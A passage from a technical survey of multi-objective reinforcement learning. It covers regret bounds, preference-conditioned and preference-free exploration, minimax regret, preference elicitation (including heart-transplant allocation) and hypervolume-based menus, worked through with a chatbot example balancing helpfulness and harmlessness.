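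The drawback of this solution is that it adds many states. With ten replies and scores in steps of 0.1, two objectives have up to 10,201 combinations of totals, which raises the worst-case regret bound for one reward by a factor of about 100. Five objectives have about ten billion combinations. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan et al., 2022) showed that even approximately maximising expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable.

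### Biased gradients

Large models learn by policy gradients, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its utility. Under SER, this direction is a weighted sum of the directions that raise each objective. Each weight is the derivative of the utility at the policy's true expected values, which the learner has to estimate from a batch of runs. Suppose the utility is the sum of the logarithms of the expected values, so the weight on harmlessness is one divided by its expected value. If the true value is 0.5 and the estimate is equally often 0.4 and 0.6, the weight averages 2.08 instead of 2. The weight is biased even though the estimate of harmlessness is right on average, and averaging over more batches of the same size does not remove the bias.

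Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show how much this bias can increase the number of samples needed. When each update uses a batch of B runs, the bias can be of order 1/√B, so keeping it below ε takes about 1/ε² runs per update. Earlier policy-gradient methods therefore needed on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples to come within ε of the best utility, compared with 1/ε² for a single reward. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 million samples instead of 10,000.

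Their solution, multi-level Monte Carlo, imitates a large batch at a small average cost.

1. Draw a level q, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on.
2. Collect 2^q runs, or a single run if 2^q exceeds a set maximum.
3. Compute the weights from the first run alone.
4. Unless the level was too high, compute the weights from all 2^q runs and from the first half of them, multiply the difference by 2^q, and add it to the result of step 3.

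Multiplying by 2^q cancels the probability of drawing level q, so on average the differences add up to the gap between the estimate from a batch of one and the estimate from the largest batch. With a maximum of 1,024 runs, the estimate has the same bias as a batch of 1,024 but needs only about 10 runs on average. The individual estimates vary more, so the algorithm takes smaller steps. Ganesh and Aggarwal prove that the algorithm needs about 1/ε² samples, which is the best possible order. They also prove that ordinary batches achieve this rate if the utility's second derivatives change smoothly, because the bias then shrinks as 1/B.

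Both results require a utility with continuous derivatives, which rules out using the lowest score as the utility. Nash welfare qualifies as long as every objective's expected value stays safely above zero. The proofs also assume that the policy remains varied enough for its data to be informative. An extra error remains if the policy class cannot represent the best policy.

In November 2026, Lin and colleagues removed the assumption about informative data by adding an exploration bonus. Their method needs about 1/ε⁴ samples if it collects new runs for every update and 1/ε² if it reuses old ones, apart from an error that depends on the policy class. It handles large problems whose transitions have a known linear structure. However, it requires a utility that splits into separate terms for each step and, in its basic form, for each state and action. This allows a penalty for departing from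 an expert's behaviour but rules out the Nash welfare of a conversation's total scores.

Despite these guarantees, a nonlinear utility can perform poorly in some training algorithms. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several nonlinear utilities in PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. All of them performed worse than a weighted sum, which the paper attributes to a conflict with that limit.

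### Learning from stored data

Recent offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset without new interaction, cover both placements of the utility. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first offline method for nonlinear welfare under SER. The method learns the weights on the objectives along with the policy, and penalises the policy for departing from the data. It was tested in a small maze with three goals, using data from 300 random runs. The version that maximised Nash welfare achieved 95% of the total reward of the version that maximised the sum. On a fairness index where 1 means equal rewards on all objectives, the Nash version scored 0.996 and the sum version scored 0.5.

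AETDICE, from June 2026, is the first offline method for ESR. It can also apply one utility to each run and another to the averages across runs. A chatbot's designers could use the per-run utility to penalise conversations with a dangerous low point and the other to keep helpfulness and harmlessness balanced over all conversations.

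## Regret when the weights change or are unknown

A weighted sum has a clear optimum, but only for the weights the designers chose. Suppose they train the chatbot with weights of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness. Style C scores 0.76 under these weights, more than any other style, so the chatbot uses C. A user with weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness values C at 0.34 and A at 0.76, so this user loses 0.42 on every answer.

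A short calculation limits such losses in general. Let w be the training weights and w′ the user's weights, and let V and V′ be the value vectors of the best policies for each. The user's loss splits into two terms:

w′·(V′ − V) = (w′ − w)·(V′ − V) + w·(V′ − V).

The last term is never positive, because no policy beats V under the training weights. Dropping it gives

loss ≤ ‖w′ − w‖₁ · maxᵢ |V′ᵢ − Vᵢ|,

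where ‖w′ − w‖₁, the L1 distance, adds up the absolute differences between the weights. In the example, the L1 distance is 1.2, and A and C differ by 0.7 on both objectives, so the bound is 0.84. The actual loss is half as large because C leads A by 0.42 under the training weights, and the bound ignores that lead. If the designers had used equal weights and settled the tie in favour of C, the bound would be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is exactly what the user loses.

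Small errors in the weights therefore cause small losses, but they can completely change the chatbot's behaviour. With training weights of (0.49, 0.51), the chatbot always uses C, while a user with weights (0.51, 0.49) prefers A. This user loses only 0.014 per answer, although styles A and C differ by 0.7 on each objective.

### Weights that change with every user

Designers can avoid the loss if each user states their weights first. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, give the example of a self-driving car whose passengers may want a steady ride or fast acceleration. In their model, an adversary announces new weights wₖ before each episode k, and the learner then chooses a policy. Its preference-conditioned regret after K episodes is

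Reg(K) = Σₖ [V*(wₖ) − wₖ·V(πₖ)],

where V*(w) is the highest weighted value that any policy can achieve under weights w, and V(πₖ) is the value vector of the learner's policy. The benchmark may use a different policy for each user, which makes it stricter than the best fixed policy.

Suppose the chatbot's users alternate between weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The benchmark uses A for one group and C for the other, and scores 0.76 on every answer. A fixed policy's average score equals its score under the average weights, (0.5, 0.5), where no policy scores above 0.55. The best fixed policy therefore loses 0.21 per answer, or 2,100 after 10,000 answers. In general, the loss per answer is the average of V*(wₖ) minus V* at the average weights. It is never negative, because V* is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. It is zero only if one policy is optimal for all the announced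 weights.

Learning more about the environment doesn't help if the learner ignores the weights. *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization* (2025) proves that, in bandits with at least two Pareto-optimal arms, any algorithm that ignores the weights has linear regret for some weights. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues with 15 objectives and 5,000 episodes, the best fixed policy had linear regret even though the weights were random rather than chosen by an adversary. A standard Q-learning algorithm that received the weights also had linear regret.

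### How MO-UCBVI adapts

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, MO-UCBVI, is given the reward functions in advance and only has to learn the transition probabilities. Users' weights don't affect these probabilities, so data from one user's episode also help with the next user.

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from all past episodes.
2. Give each state-action pair a bonus of order √(min{d, S}·H²·log(HSNK/δ)/n), where n is the number of past visits to the pair, δ the allowed probability of failure, and d, S, N and H are the numbers of objectives, states, actions and steps.
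3. Receive the user's weights and combine the reward functions into one.
4. Work backwards from the last step, adding reward, bonus and the estimated value of what follows.
5. Follow the policy with the highest estimated values and store the transitions it produces.

This differs from the usual optimistic approach to a single reward only in step 3 and in the factor min{d, S} in the bonus. The factor is needed because the estimates have to be optimistic for every possible weight vector, since the next user could have any of them. Wu and colleagues place a fine grid over the weights and require the estimates to hold at all grid points at once. Between grid points, the optimal value changes by at most H times the L1 distance. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, but the squared bonus depends only on the logarithm of that number, which is proportional to d. A grid over all possible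 lists of state values gives S in place of d, and they use whichever is smaller.

With a more refined bonus, the regret is at most of order √(min{d, S}·H²SNK), up to logarithmic factors. The power of H is lower than in the usual √(H³SNK) bound for one reward because Wu and colleagues assume that transition probabilities are the same at every step. With 10 steps, 20 states and 5 actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average loss falls to 1 point out of 10 after 10,000 episodes for one objective, 20,000 for two, 150,000 for 15, and 200,000 for 20 or more.

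The results also cover some nonlinear utilities, as long as the utility applies to the reward at each step and changes smoothly with the weights. They do not cover utilities applied to the total rewards from a whole conversation.

Wu and colleagues also state a lower bound of the same order, which would make MO-UCBVI optimal up to logarithmic factors. But the proof relies on their lower bound for exploration without weights, and Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, points out that a lemma behind that bound is false as stated. When weights sum to one, all actions in the supposedly hard example have nearly the same weighted value, so choosing the wrong one loses very little value. The upper bound still holds, but it may overstate how much regret grows with the number of objectives.

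*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) uses a simpler construction for its own lower bound. Each objective has a separate part of the environment containing a two-armed bandit, and the weights cycle through the objectives, with all the weight on one at a time. With d objectives and T episodes, the learner faces d unrelated bandits for T/d episodes each. Its regret is of order √(T/d) on each bandit, and so of order √(dT) in total. This shows how changing weights can slow learning, but the number of states also grows with d, so it doesn't show that extra objectives increase regret in an environment of fixed size.

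### Exploring before any weights are known

Sometimes no weights are available until learning is over, for example when developers test a system before it has any users. Wu and colleagues call this preference-free exploration. The learner collects data without any weights, then must produce a near-optimal policy for whatever weights it receives, without collecting more data.

The paper's algorithm, PF-UCB, explores by running a version of MO-UCBVI with all weights set to zero. This leaves only the bonus, which is largest where data are scarce and so directs exploration there. When a user supplies weights, the algorithm computes an optimistic policy for those weights for each exploration episode, using the data available at that point, and returns one of these policies at random. Exploration uses a slightly larger bonus than planning, which keeps the planning error in each episode within a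 constant factor of the exploration error. The total exploration error over K episodes grows as √K, so the average error shrinks as 1/√K.

PF-UCB needs on the order of min{d, S}·H³SN/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the best value for every set of weights. In the example above, with two objectives and an error of 1 point, this is about 200,000 episodes. It would be about two million if users could specify any reward function, not just a weighted sum of two known ones. Qiu and colleagues' two-stage version of TchRL separates exploration from planning in the same way for Chebyshev scores.

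Wang shows that extra objectives can be much cheaper when the learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it asks about. The number of queries is then of order

(S·N·H³/ε²)·min{S, log(e·d)},

up to other logarithmic factors, where later rewards count for less and H is the effective number of steps. Wang proves a matching lower bound. For 15 objectives, the last factor is about 3.7 instead of 15, and with 20 states it would reach its cap only at about 180 million objectives. The saving comes from the overlap between similar weights. Wang approximates each weighted reward in stages, from coarse to fine. The coarse stages have few cases to cover, and the fine stages only correct small differences, which are easier to estimate. These results don't settle the cost without a simulator, because a learner then has to reach a state before it can learn anything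 about it.

Both guarantees hold for all weights at once, so they still apply if someone chooses the weights after seeing the results. For the chatbot, preference-free exploration means measuring both scores of every style. If each estimate is within 0.01 of the true score, the style with the highest estimated weighted score has a true weighted score within 0.02 of the best possible for any user.

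### One policy for unknown weights

If the chatbot never learns a user's weights, it needs one policy for everyone. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2012) defines the maximum regret of a decision as its largest loss under any utility considered possible. The minimax-regret decision has the smallest maximum regret. A Bayesian approach instead puts a probability distribution on the utilities and chooses the decision with the smallest average regret. The table compares the two decisions, using a uniform distribution over the weight on helpfulness for the averages.

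| Policy | Average regret | Maximum regret | Worst-off user cares only about |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.175 | 0.7 | harmlessness |
| B | 0.225 | 0.4 | either objective |
| C | 0.175 | 0.7 | helpfulness |
| D | 0.325 | 0.5 | either objective |
| Fair coin between A and C | 0.175 | 0.35 | either objective |

B has the lowest maximum regret among the fixed styles, and the coin has a lower one still. D has a lower maximum regret than A and C, although B dominates D and nothing dominates A or C. This is because D is mediocre for everyone, while A and C each serve some users very badly. D can never beat B on this measure because every user prefers B to D.

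For weighted sums, the average regret of a policy π is E[V*(w)] − E[w]·V(π). The first term is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies depends only on the mean weights. For example, one designer may be certain that all users weight helpfulness and harmlessness equally, while another thinks that half care only about helpfulness and half only about harmlessness. Both would rank all policies the same way.

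For a fixed policy, regret is a convex function of the weights, so maximum regret occurs at a corner of the set of possible weights. If all weights are possible, each corner puts all the weight on one objective, and maximum regret is the policy's largest shortfall from the best achievable value on any single objective. Minimax regret over all weights therefore selects the same policy as a Chebyshev score with equal weights and without its small constant, and shares that score's sensitivity to newly added styles.

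Minimax regret can lead to high average regret when extreme users are rare. Suppose 95% of users have weights (0.8, 0.2) and 5% have (0.2, 0.8). Always using A gives the minority a regret of 0.42 per answer and the majority none, for an average of 0.021. The coin, which is the minimax choice for these two groups, gives everyone a regret of 0.21, but that limit holds whatever each group's share of users turns out to be. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) makes the same tradeoff in sequential problems with uncertain rewards, and describes it as a game in which an adversary picks the reward function after seeing the policy. The worst-case bound doesn't require a distribution over rewards, so the approach is attractive when there are no good grounds for choosing one.

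### Training one language model for many weights

The choice between averages and worst cases also arises when a model learns to follow stated weights. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained language models with instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" in the prompt. Developers usually draw the training weights from a fixed distribution and maximise the average weighted reward. A model can then do badly on rare weights with little effect on the average. If 1% of the training weights fall in some region, a 0.5 drop in reward there lowers the average by only 0.005.

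The best distribution also varies between tasks. When Lee and colleagues mostly used balanced weights, the model covered the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness well, but its range of trade-offs between humour and helpfulness collapsed. Training on more extreme weights restored it. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore shifts the distribution during training towards weights for which the current model receives the least reward. On two safety and helpfulness datasets and a summarisation task, MAESTRO produced the best Pareto front in most tests. It took about nine GPU-hours, a tenth of the time needed to train a separate model for each set of weights.

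MAESTRO, however, looks for low reward rather than high regret. With the chatbot's four styles, even a perfect model scores only 0.55 under equal weights, compared with 0.9 when one objective has all the weight. An adversary that looks for low reward would therefore keep returning to equal weights, where the perfect model has no regret. It could miss a regret of 0.2 when a user cares only about helpfulness and the model scores 0.7 instead of 0.9. Lee and colleagues rescale rewards within each batch, which may change this pattern. An adversary based on regret would need an estimate of V* for each set of weights, which would take a lot of computation for a language model.

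### Asking users to compare options

Designers can also reduce the uncertainty by asking users questions. Few people can give a numerical weight for harmlessness, but most can say which of two options they prefer. If a user with weights w prefers x to y, then w·(x − y) is at least zero, which rules out some possible weights. Regret-based elicitation chooses questions that are likely to reduce the maximum regret and stops when that regret is low enough.

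For the chatbot, one question is enough to reduce maximum regret to zero. If a user prefers A to C, their weight on helpfulness is at least 0.5. The exact weight is still unknown, but A is the best style for any weight from 0.5 to 1.

Larger problems need more questions, but the number can stay manageable. *RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) generates candidate weights, finds a good solution for each, and asks the user to compare some of these solutions. It needed at most 25 questions on route-planning problems with 300 cities and seven objectives. An earlier method needed 30 to 60 on smaller problems with 150 cities and six objectives.

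These methods depend on the assumed form of the utility. A user who likes balance might prefer B to both A and C, but no weighted sum can represent this preference. Preferring B to A implies a helpfulness weight of at most 3/7, and preferring B to C implies one of at least 4/7. A method that assumes a weighted sum would treat one of the user's answers as a mistake. Given only the answer that the user prefers B to A, it would recommend C. Benabbou and colleagues' method can also use more flexible functions, including some that reward balance, if they are linear in their unknown parameters.

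### Heart transplants

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) also applies elicitation, in this case to allocating donor hearts. The researchers asked 26 people from academic communities how an allocation system should balance six objectives, including life years gained, survival on the waiting list and access for disadvantaged patients. Participants compared the overall results of two systems, whereas earlier surveys had often asked which of two patients should come first. An optimisation algorithm determined the allocation rule.

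The method first asks up to 30 questions that each cut through the centre of the remaining weights. In a second phase, it compares candidates from a fine grid and discards those that earlier answers have ruled out. This second phase guarantees a limit on the expected number of questions. Participants answered about 40 questions on average (range 17 to 74), excluding people who stopped early. On ten further questions each, the learned weights matched 76% of the answers exactly, or 91% when Zilberstein and colleagues did not count errors on options whose scores differed by less than 0.1. Language models that also read participants' explanations did no better than the weighted sums. The weighted sum therefore approximated what participants wanted reasonably well, but did not capture it completely.

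The participants' weights were averaged and used to train an allocation policy. The table shows how the policy performed in a simulation based on real records from April to December 2019. The benchmark is the optimal allocation given full knowledge of all future donors and patients.

| Policy | Weighted score | Regret | Share of optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current US policy | 0.308 | 0.158 | 66% |
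| Most life years gained | 0.430 | 0.036 | 92% |
| Trained on elicited weights | 0.441 | 0.025 | 95% |
| Optimum with hindsight | 0.466 | 0 | 100% |

Most of the improvement over the current policy doesn't depend on the survey, since a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most life years already reaches 92%. The elicited weights mainly improved access. Transplant rates for patients from disadvantaged communities rose from 60.8% under the simple rule to 66.2%, while the life years gained per donor heart fell by about 0.1.

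The scores use average weights, so they don't measure how satisfied each participant would be. Life years had an average weight of 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.17, and waiting-list survival had an average of 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The survey at least makes this disagreement visible, which comparisons pooled from many people would not.

Zilberstein and colleagues could have stopped elicitation as soon as the regret was low, without learning the weights accurately. They decided against this because the available policies change over time, and a regret bound for one set of policies generally does not hold for another. In the chatbot example, A has a maximum regret of zero among the four styles after the user has said that they prefer A to C. If the designers then add a style worth (0.7, 0.7), A's maximum regret rises to 0.15, because the user may weight the two objectives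 equally.

An accurate estimate of the weights remains useful when the available policies change. If the estimate is within an L1 distance of 0.05 of the true weights, the best policy for the estimated weights loses at most 0.05 times the largest difference between policies on any objective, whichever policies are available. Learning the weights this accurately takes more questions than choosing among a few fixed options. Learning d weights to within ε takes at least on the order of d·log(1/ε) comparisons, and Zilberstein and colleagues prove that the number can grow exponentially with d when the utility can be any function that never falls as an objective improves.

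### A few policies instead of one

Uncertainty about weights causes less regret if designers can keep several policies. The best single policy for the chatbot has a maximum regret of 0.35, but keeping both A and C reduces it to zero if each user gets the one that suits them.

The same idea works when the welfare function is uncertain. Kim and colleagues build their portfolios for p-means by starting at a very low p, where the p-mean depends almost entirely on the lowest score. They find the best policy there, search for a higher p up to which that policy still achieves the required share α of the best possible value, and add the best policy for that higher p. They repeat this until they reach p = 1. A policy's p-mean never falls as p rises, so checking the two ends of an interval guarantees the share in between. The best possible value also rises by at least a fixed factor each time they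 add a policy, which limits the portfolio to order ln κ/ln(1/α) policies, where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. For κ = 10 and α = 0.9, this is about 22, up to a constant.

In experiments, portfolios never needed more than ten policies. For allocating aid to 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a simulated disaster, a single policy achieved at least 71% of the best value for every p, a portfolio of two achieved 90% and a portfolio of four achieved 99.8%. Five policies picked at random achieved only 63%. Finding the portfolio of four took 43 optimisations, but another method reached 92% with two optimisations. These percentages are relative to the best policy in a fixed collection that Kim and colleagues had already trained, so they would be lower if compared with a better policy from outside it.

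A guaranteed share of the best value also differs from a regret bound. A 90% share allows a regret of up to 10% of the best value, so the allowed regret grows with the best value. Which policies belong in the portfolio depends on what is uncertain. If the users' weights are unknown, the chatbot needs A and C, and B is useless. If the designers are instead unsure how strongly to favour balance in each answer, B alone comes close to the best value for every p, while A and C both drop to 40% of it when only the lower score counts.

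## Regret for a set of policies: hypervolume

Designers who don't know what users want can offer a set of policies and leave the choice for later. A portfolio for welfare functions is one such set, but it requires a known family of utilities. When the family is unknown, researchers usually score a set of policies by its hypervolume, the volume of the region that its value vectors dominate.

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models. Its example is a user who asks for help lowering their taxes. Suggesting tax evasion is helpful but harmful, while suggesting a move to a low-tax country is harmless but useless to most people. The paper's method, HaM, trains several policies together (five by default) to maximise their joint hypervolume. The policies share one network except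 for its last layer, so the whole set needs about as much memory as a single model. Joint training also discourages near-copies, because they add almost no hypervolume, whereas policies trained separately on different weightings of the objectives can turn out almost alike.

To compute hypervolume, someone first fixes a reference point z that is worse than every policy on every objective. With two objectives, each policy covers the rectangle between z and its value vector. The hypervolume HV(S) of a menu S is the area that these rectangles cover together, counting overlaps once. With F for the Pareto front, the menu's hypervolume regret is

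HV(F) − HV(S).

From the reference point (0, 0), style A covers 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, C also covers 0.18, and B covers 0.25. Together they cover only 0.41 because their rectangles overlap. D adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside B's. A menu of A and B covers 0.33, so its regret is 0.41 − 0.33 = 0.08. A menu of A and C covers 0.32 and has a regret of 0.09.

Hypervolume is popular because it always increases when a menu gains a new Pareto-optimal option that beats the reference point on every objective. *Top-k Pareto Bandits* (Gutowski, Chhel and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the only preference-free indicator with this property.

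### The value judgement in the reference point

Moving the reference point to (−1, −1) reverses the ranking of the two pairs. A and B now cover 2.73, while A and C cover 3.12. Dropping B from the full set of A, B and C always loses the same square, with area 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Dropping C loses a strip 0.4 high that extends to the reference point, so the loss grows from 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 at (0, 0) to 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48 at (−1, −1). The two losses are equal at (−0.025, −0.025), so a tiny shift from the origin is enough to change which pair is better.

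Researchers place the reference point in different ways. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) uses the origin after normalising each objective. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) sets it a tenth of the range below the lowest value among the non-dominated solutions. For the chatbot this gives (0.13, 0.13), and with that point B alone covers more than A and C together. In HaM, a tuning parameter plays the same role by setting the level below which a policy's score on an objective counts as zero. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) reports no consensus on where to put the point when the decision-maker has no clear preference.

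*Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes how a distant reference point favours extreme options, while a near one gives more weight to options in the middle. Choosing the point therefore means deciding how much to care about users with extreme preferences compared with users who want balance. Hypervolume is preference-free only in the sense that nobody has to state weights. For a single policy measured from (0, 0), it is the product of the scores, so it ranks policies exactly as Nash welfare does.

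Even with an agreed reference point, volume may not match what users gain. Hayes and colleagues object that, if users are known to maximise weighted sums, some policies add volume without adding any utility. B is such a policy, because no weighted sum ranks it first. Two other measures avoid the reference point:

- Expected utility is the average, over a distribution of weights, of the value that each user gets from the best policy on the menu. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) uses evenly distributed weights.
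- The ε-indicator, used in *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022), is the smallest ε such that every point on the front is at most ε better, on each objective, than some policy on the menu.

| Menu | Volume from (0.13, 0.13) | Volume from (0, 0) | Volume from (−1, −1) | Expected utility | ε-indicator (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
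| A, B, C | 0.193 | 0.41 | 3.21 | 0.725 | 0 |
| A, B | 0.165 | 0.33 | 2.73 | 0.614 | 0.4 |
| A, C | 0.103 | 0.32 | 3.12 | 0.725 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.137 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Both alternatives prefer A and C to A and B. Expected utility has its own value judgement, however, in the distribution of weights.

### Volume as an average over directions

Hypervolume belongs to a whole set, so a learner that tries one option at a time cannot directly use it as a reward. Zhang and Golovin (2020), in *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization*, found a way to split it into scores for single options. For d objectives and value vectors y,

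HV(S) = c · E[max over y in S of s(y − z)], with s(y) = (minᵢ yᵢ/λᵢ)ᵈ.

Here λ is a random direction, a list of positive numbers whose squares sum to one, and c is a constant that depends only on d. The quantity minᵢ yᵢ/λᵢ is the distance from the reference point, in direction λ, to the edge of the region that y covers. The maximum over the menu is the distance to the edge of the whole covered region. Averaging the d-th power of this distance over all directions and multiplying by c gives the volume. With two objectives, c is π/4, as in the formula for the area of a quarter circle.

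In the direction that treats both objectives equally, a line from (0, 0) stays inside B's rectangle for a distance of 0.71, but inside A's or C's for only 0.28. B has the highest score in 52% of all directions, and A and C in 24% each. Choosing directions at random can therefore lead to B, while choosing weighted sums at random never does. If the lines start from (−1, −1) instead, B has the highest score in only 14% of directions.

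Zhang and Golovin's algorithm draws a new direction in each round and tries the option whose optimistic estimates score highest in that direction. The menu consists of everything tried so far. They state that the hypervolume regret, summed over T rounds, is at most of order

d²·√(n·γ·T·log T),

where n is the number of inputs that describe an option and γ measures how much T observations can reveal about the objectives. If γ grows slowly, the regret of the menu after T rounds then shrinks roughly as 1/√T.

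The proof wrongly treats the direction for which the learner chose its latest option as a new random direction. If the learner already knew every score, each option would be the best one for its own direction, and the argument would give zero regret after a single round. But no single style covers more than 0.25 of the chatbot's total hypervolume of 0.41, so some regret would remain. The 1/√T rate therefore accounts for the regret from having to learn the scores, but not for the regret from having too few options to cover the front.

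### Why covering a front gets harder with more objectives

Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Scalarizations for Sublinear Hypervolume Regret*, assumes that the whole front is known, which isolates the regret that comes from covering it with only T options. Zhang summarises this regret as order T^(−1/d), but the theorems are slightly less exact. Random directions achieve a regret of order T^(−1/(d+1)) on any front, and on some problems even the best possible set of T options has a regret of at least order T^(−1/(d−1)). With four or more objectives, this lower bound shrinks more slowly than 1/√T, so the earlier rate cannot hold for such problems.

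The chatbot example shows where these rates come from. If the chatbot may randomise, its front is the straight edge from A to C, which has a hypervolume of 0.565 measured from (0, 0). A set of T evenly spaced mixtures leaves T − 1 triangles uncovered, and their total area, 0.245/(T − 1), is the regret. This is 0.245 with only A and C in the set, and 0.0245 with 11 mixtures. Making the spacing ten times finer cuts the regret by a factor of ten and takes about ten times as many policies.

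With three objectives, the front is a surface, so spacing policies ten times more closely in both dimensions takes about 100 times as many. With d objectives, it takes about 10^(d−1) times as many, which is 10,000 for five objectives and a billion for ten. The rate for Pareto regret doesn't depend on the number of objectives because the learner only has to reach one point on the front.

These rates describe continuous fronts. If the chatbot has only its four fixed styles, a menu of three covers everything. A larger finite set can still have many Pareto-optimal options, and adding objectives usually increases their number.

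Zhang also combines the two costs for linear bandits, where each option is a list of p numbers and each objective is an unknown linear function of them. The learner spends half its rounds exploring and half following optimistic estimates in random directions. For a fixed number of objectives, its hypervolume regret is at most of order

p·√(log T/T) + T^(−1/(d+1)).

The first term is the regret from learning, and the second is the regret from covering the Pareto front with finitely many policies. With two or more objectives, the second term shrinks more slowly and eventually becomes the larger of the two.

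In simulations with 2, 6 and 10 objectives, hypervolume scores in random directions covered more volume than Chebyshev scores or weighted sums, most clearly with 10 objectives. When there were three objectives and the front was known, hypervolume scores did better if the front curved inwards, but Chebyshev scores sometimes did better if it bulged outwards.

### Regret for a slate of options

A system that shows users several answers at once needs a good menu in every round. Gutowski and colleagues, in their paper of July 2026, study a learner that picks a slate of k arms out of N in each round and observes the rewards of all k. Their regret is

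R(T) = Σₜ [(1 − 1/e)·V* − HV(Sₜ)],

where Sₜ is the slate in round t, V* is the largest hypervolume of any slate of k arms, and both volumes use true mean rewards. The benchmark is therefore about 63% of the best slate's volume.

The factor comes from the greedy method, which builds a slate by repeatedly adding the arm that contributes the most new volume. An arm adds no more volume to a slate than to any subset of that slate, because the full slate already covers at least as much of the arm's rectangle. Adding all k arms of the best slate would close the remaining gap to V*, so the best single addition closes at least 1/k of it. After k additions, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e.

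The greedy method often does much better than this guarantee. For example, with the reference point at (−0.1, −0.1), the best pair is A and C, with a volume of 0.51. The greedy method starts with B, which has the largest volume on its own, and ends with a pair whose volume is 0.48, or 94% of the best.

Gutowski and colleagues are wrong to describe the factor as unavoidable for any polynomial-time algorithm. Bringmann, Cabello and Emmerich (2018), in *Maximum Volume Subset Selection for Anchored Boxes*, note that with two objectives an algorithm can find the best slate exactly in polynomial time. They prove that the problem is NP-hard with three or more objectives, but also give an efficient algorithm that comes as close to the best volume as desired for any fixed number of objectives.

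The lenient benchmark can make the regret meaningless. For slates of two chatbot styles, with hypervolume measured from (0, 0), the benchmark is 0.63 × 0.33, or about 0.21. Even the worst pair, B and D, has a hypervolume of 0.25, so every learner has negative regret, including one that picks its slates at random.

Their algorithm, THV-UCB, plays every arm at least twice, then builds each slate greedily, using upper confidence bounds in place of the true means. Before each choice, it drops any arm whose upper bounds are all at or below another arm's lower bounds.

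Its regret is at most of order d·√(NkT·log T) on every problem, with high probability. A second bound, of order N·k^2.5·log T/Δ, grows much more slowly with T. Here Δ is the smallest gap, across all steps, between the volume added by the greedy method's choice and by the next-best arm when the true means are known. This bound requires a single best choice at every step, which the chatbot example lacks when volume is measured from (0, 0), because styles A and C each add 0.08 after B. Gutowski and colleagues prove no lower bounds, so it is unclear how far either result could improve.

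They compared THV-UCB with 12 other learning methods and with random slates, using 36 arms, slates of three, two objectives and 2,000 rounds. The table shows the average hypervolume over the last 100 rounds. The Pareto UCB1 in the table is a version adapted to slates.

| Shape of the front | THV-UCB | Best rival | Pareto UCB1 | Random slates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.288 | 0.246 | 0.152 | 0.092 |
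| Quarter circle | 0.664 | 0.606 | 0.471 | 0.236 |
| Quarter circle with a gap in the middle | 0.656 | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.223 |
| Curve closer to a square | 0.854 | 0.829 | 0.717 | 0.388 |

THV-UCB came first on all four fronts. Its lead was 17% on the straight line (the paper's text gives 27%) but less than 1% on the quarter circle with a gap. A straight front is hard for methods that score arms one at a time. For example, an equally weighted sum gives every arm on the front the same score, so it doesn't favour a slate that is spread out. None of the four fronts curves inwards, so the tests omit the shape that is hardest for weighted sums.

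The final regrets in the paper are less informative than these volumes. THV-UCB's late slates cover far more than 63% of the best volume, so its regret should be strongly negative by the paper's definition, but the paper reports small positive values between 2.7 and 7.2.

### Probing several options and using one

*Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, February 2026) studies a learner that measures q arms in each round but uses only one. For example, a phone might test several wireless links before sending data over one, or a chatbot might draft several answers, score them and send one.

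Shi tracks a hypervolume gap and scalarised regret for a given concave utility, and the algorithm has a separate mode for each. The hypervolume gap compares the Pareto front with the outcomes of all the arms used so far. The comparison includes mixtures on both sides, so A and C are enough to cover the chatbot's whole front.

| | Hypervolume mode | Utility mode |
|---|---|---|
| Arms to measure | the q arms whose optimistic values cover the most volume together, chosen greedily | the q arms with the highest optimistic utility |
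| Arm to use | the one whose outcome adds the most volume to past outcomes | the one whose outcome has the highest utility |
| Bound, up to logarithms | m·d/√(qT) + d/√T for the gap after T rounds | L·d·√(NT/q) for the total regret |

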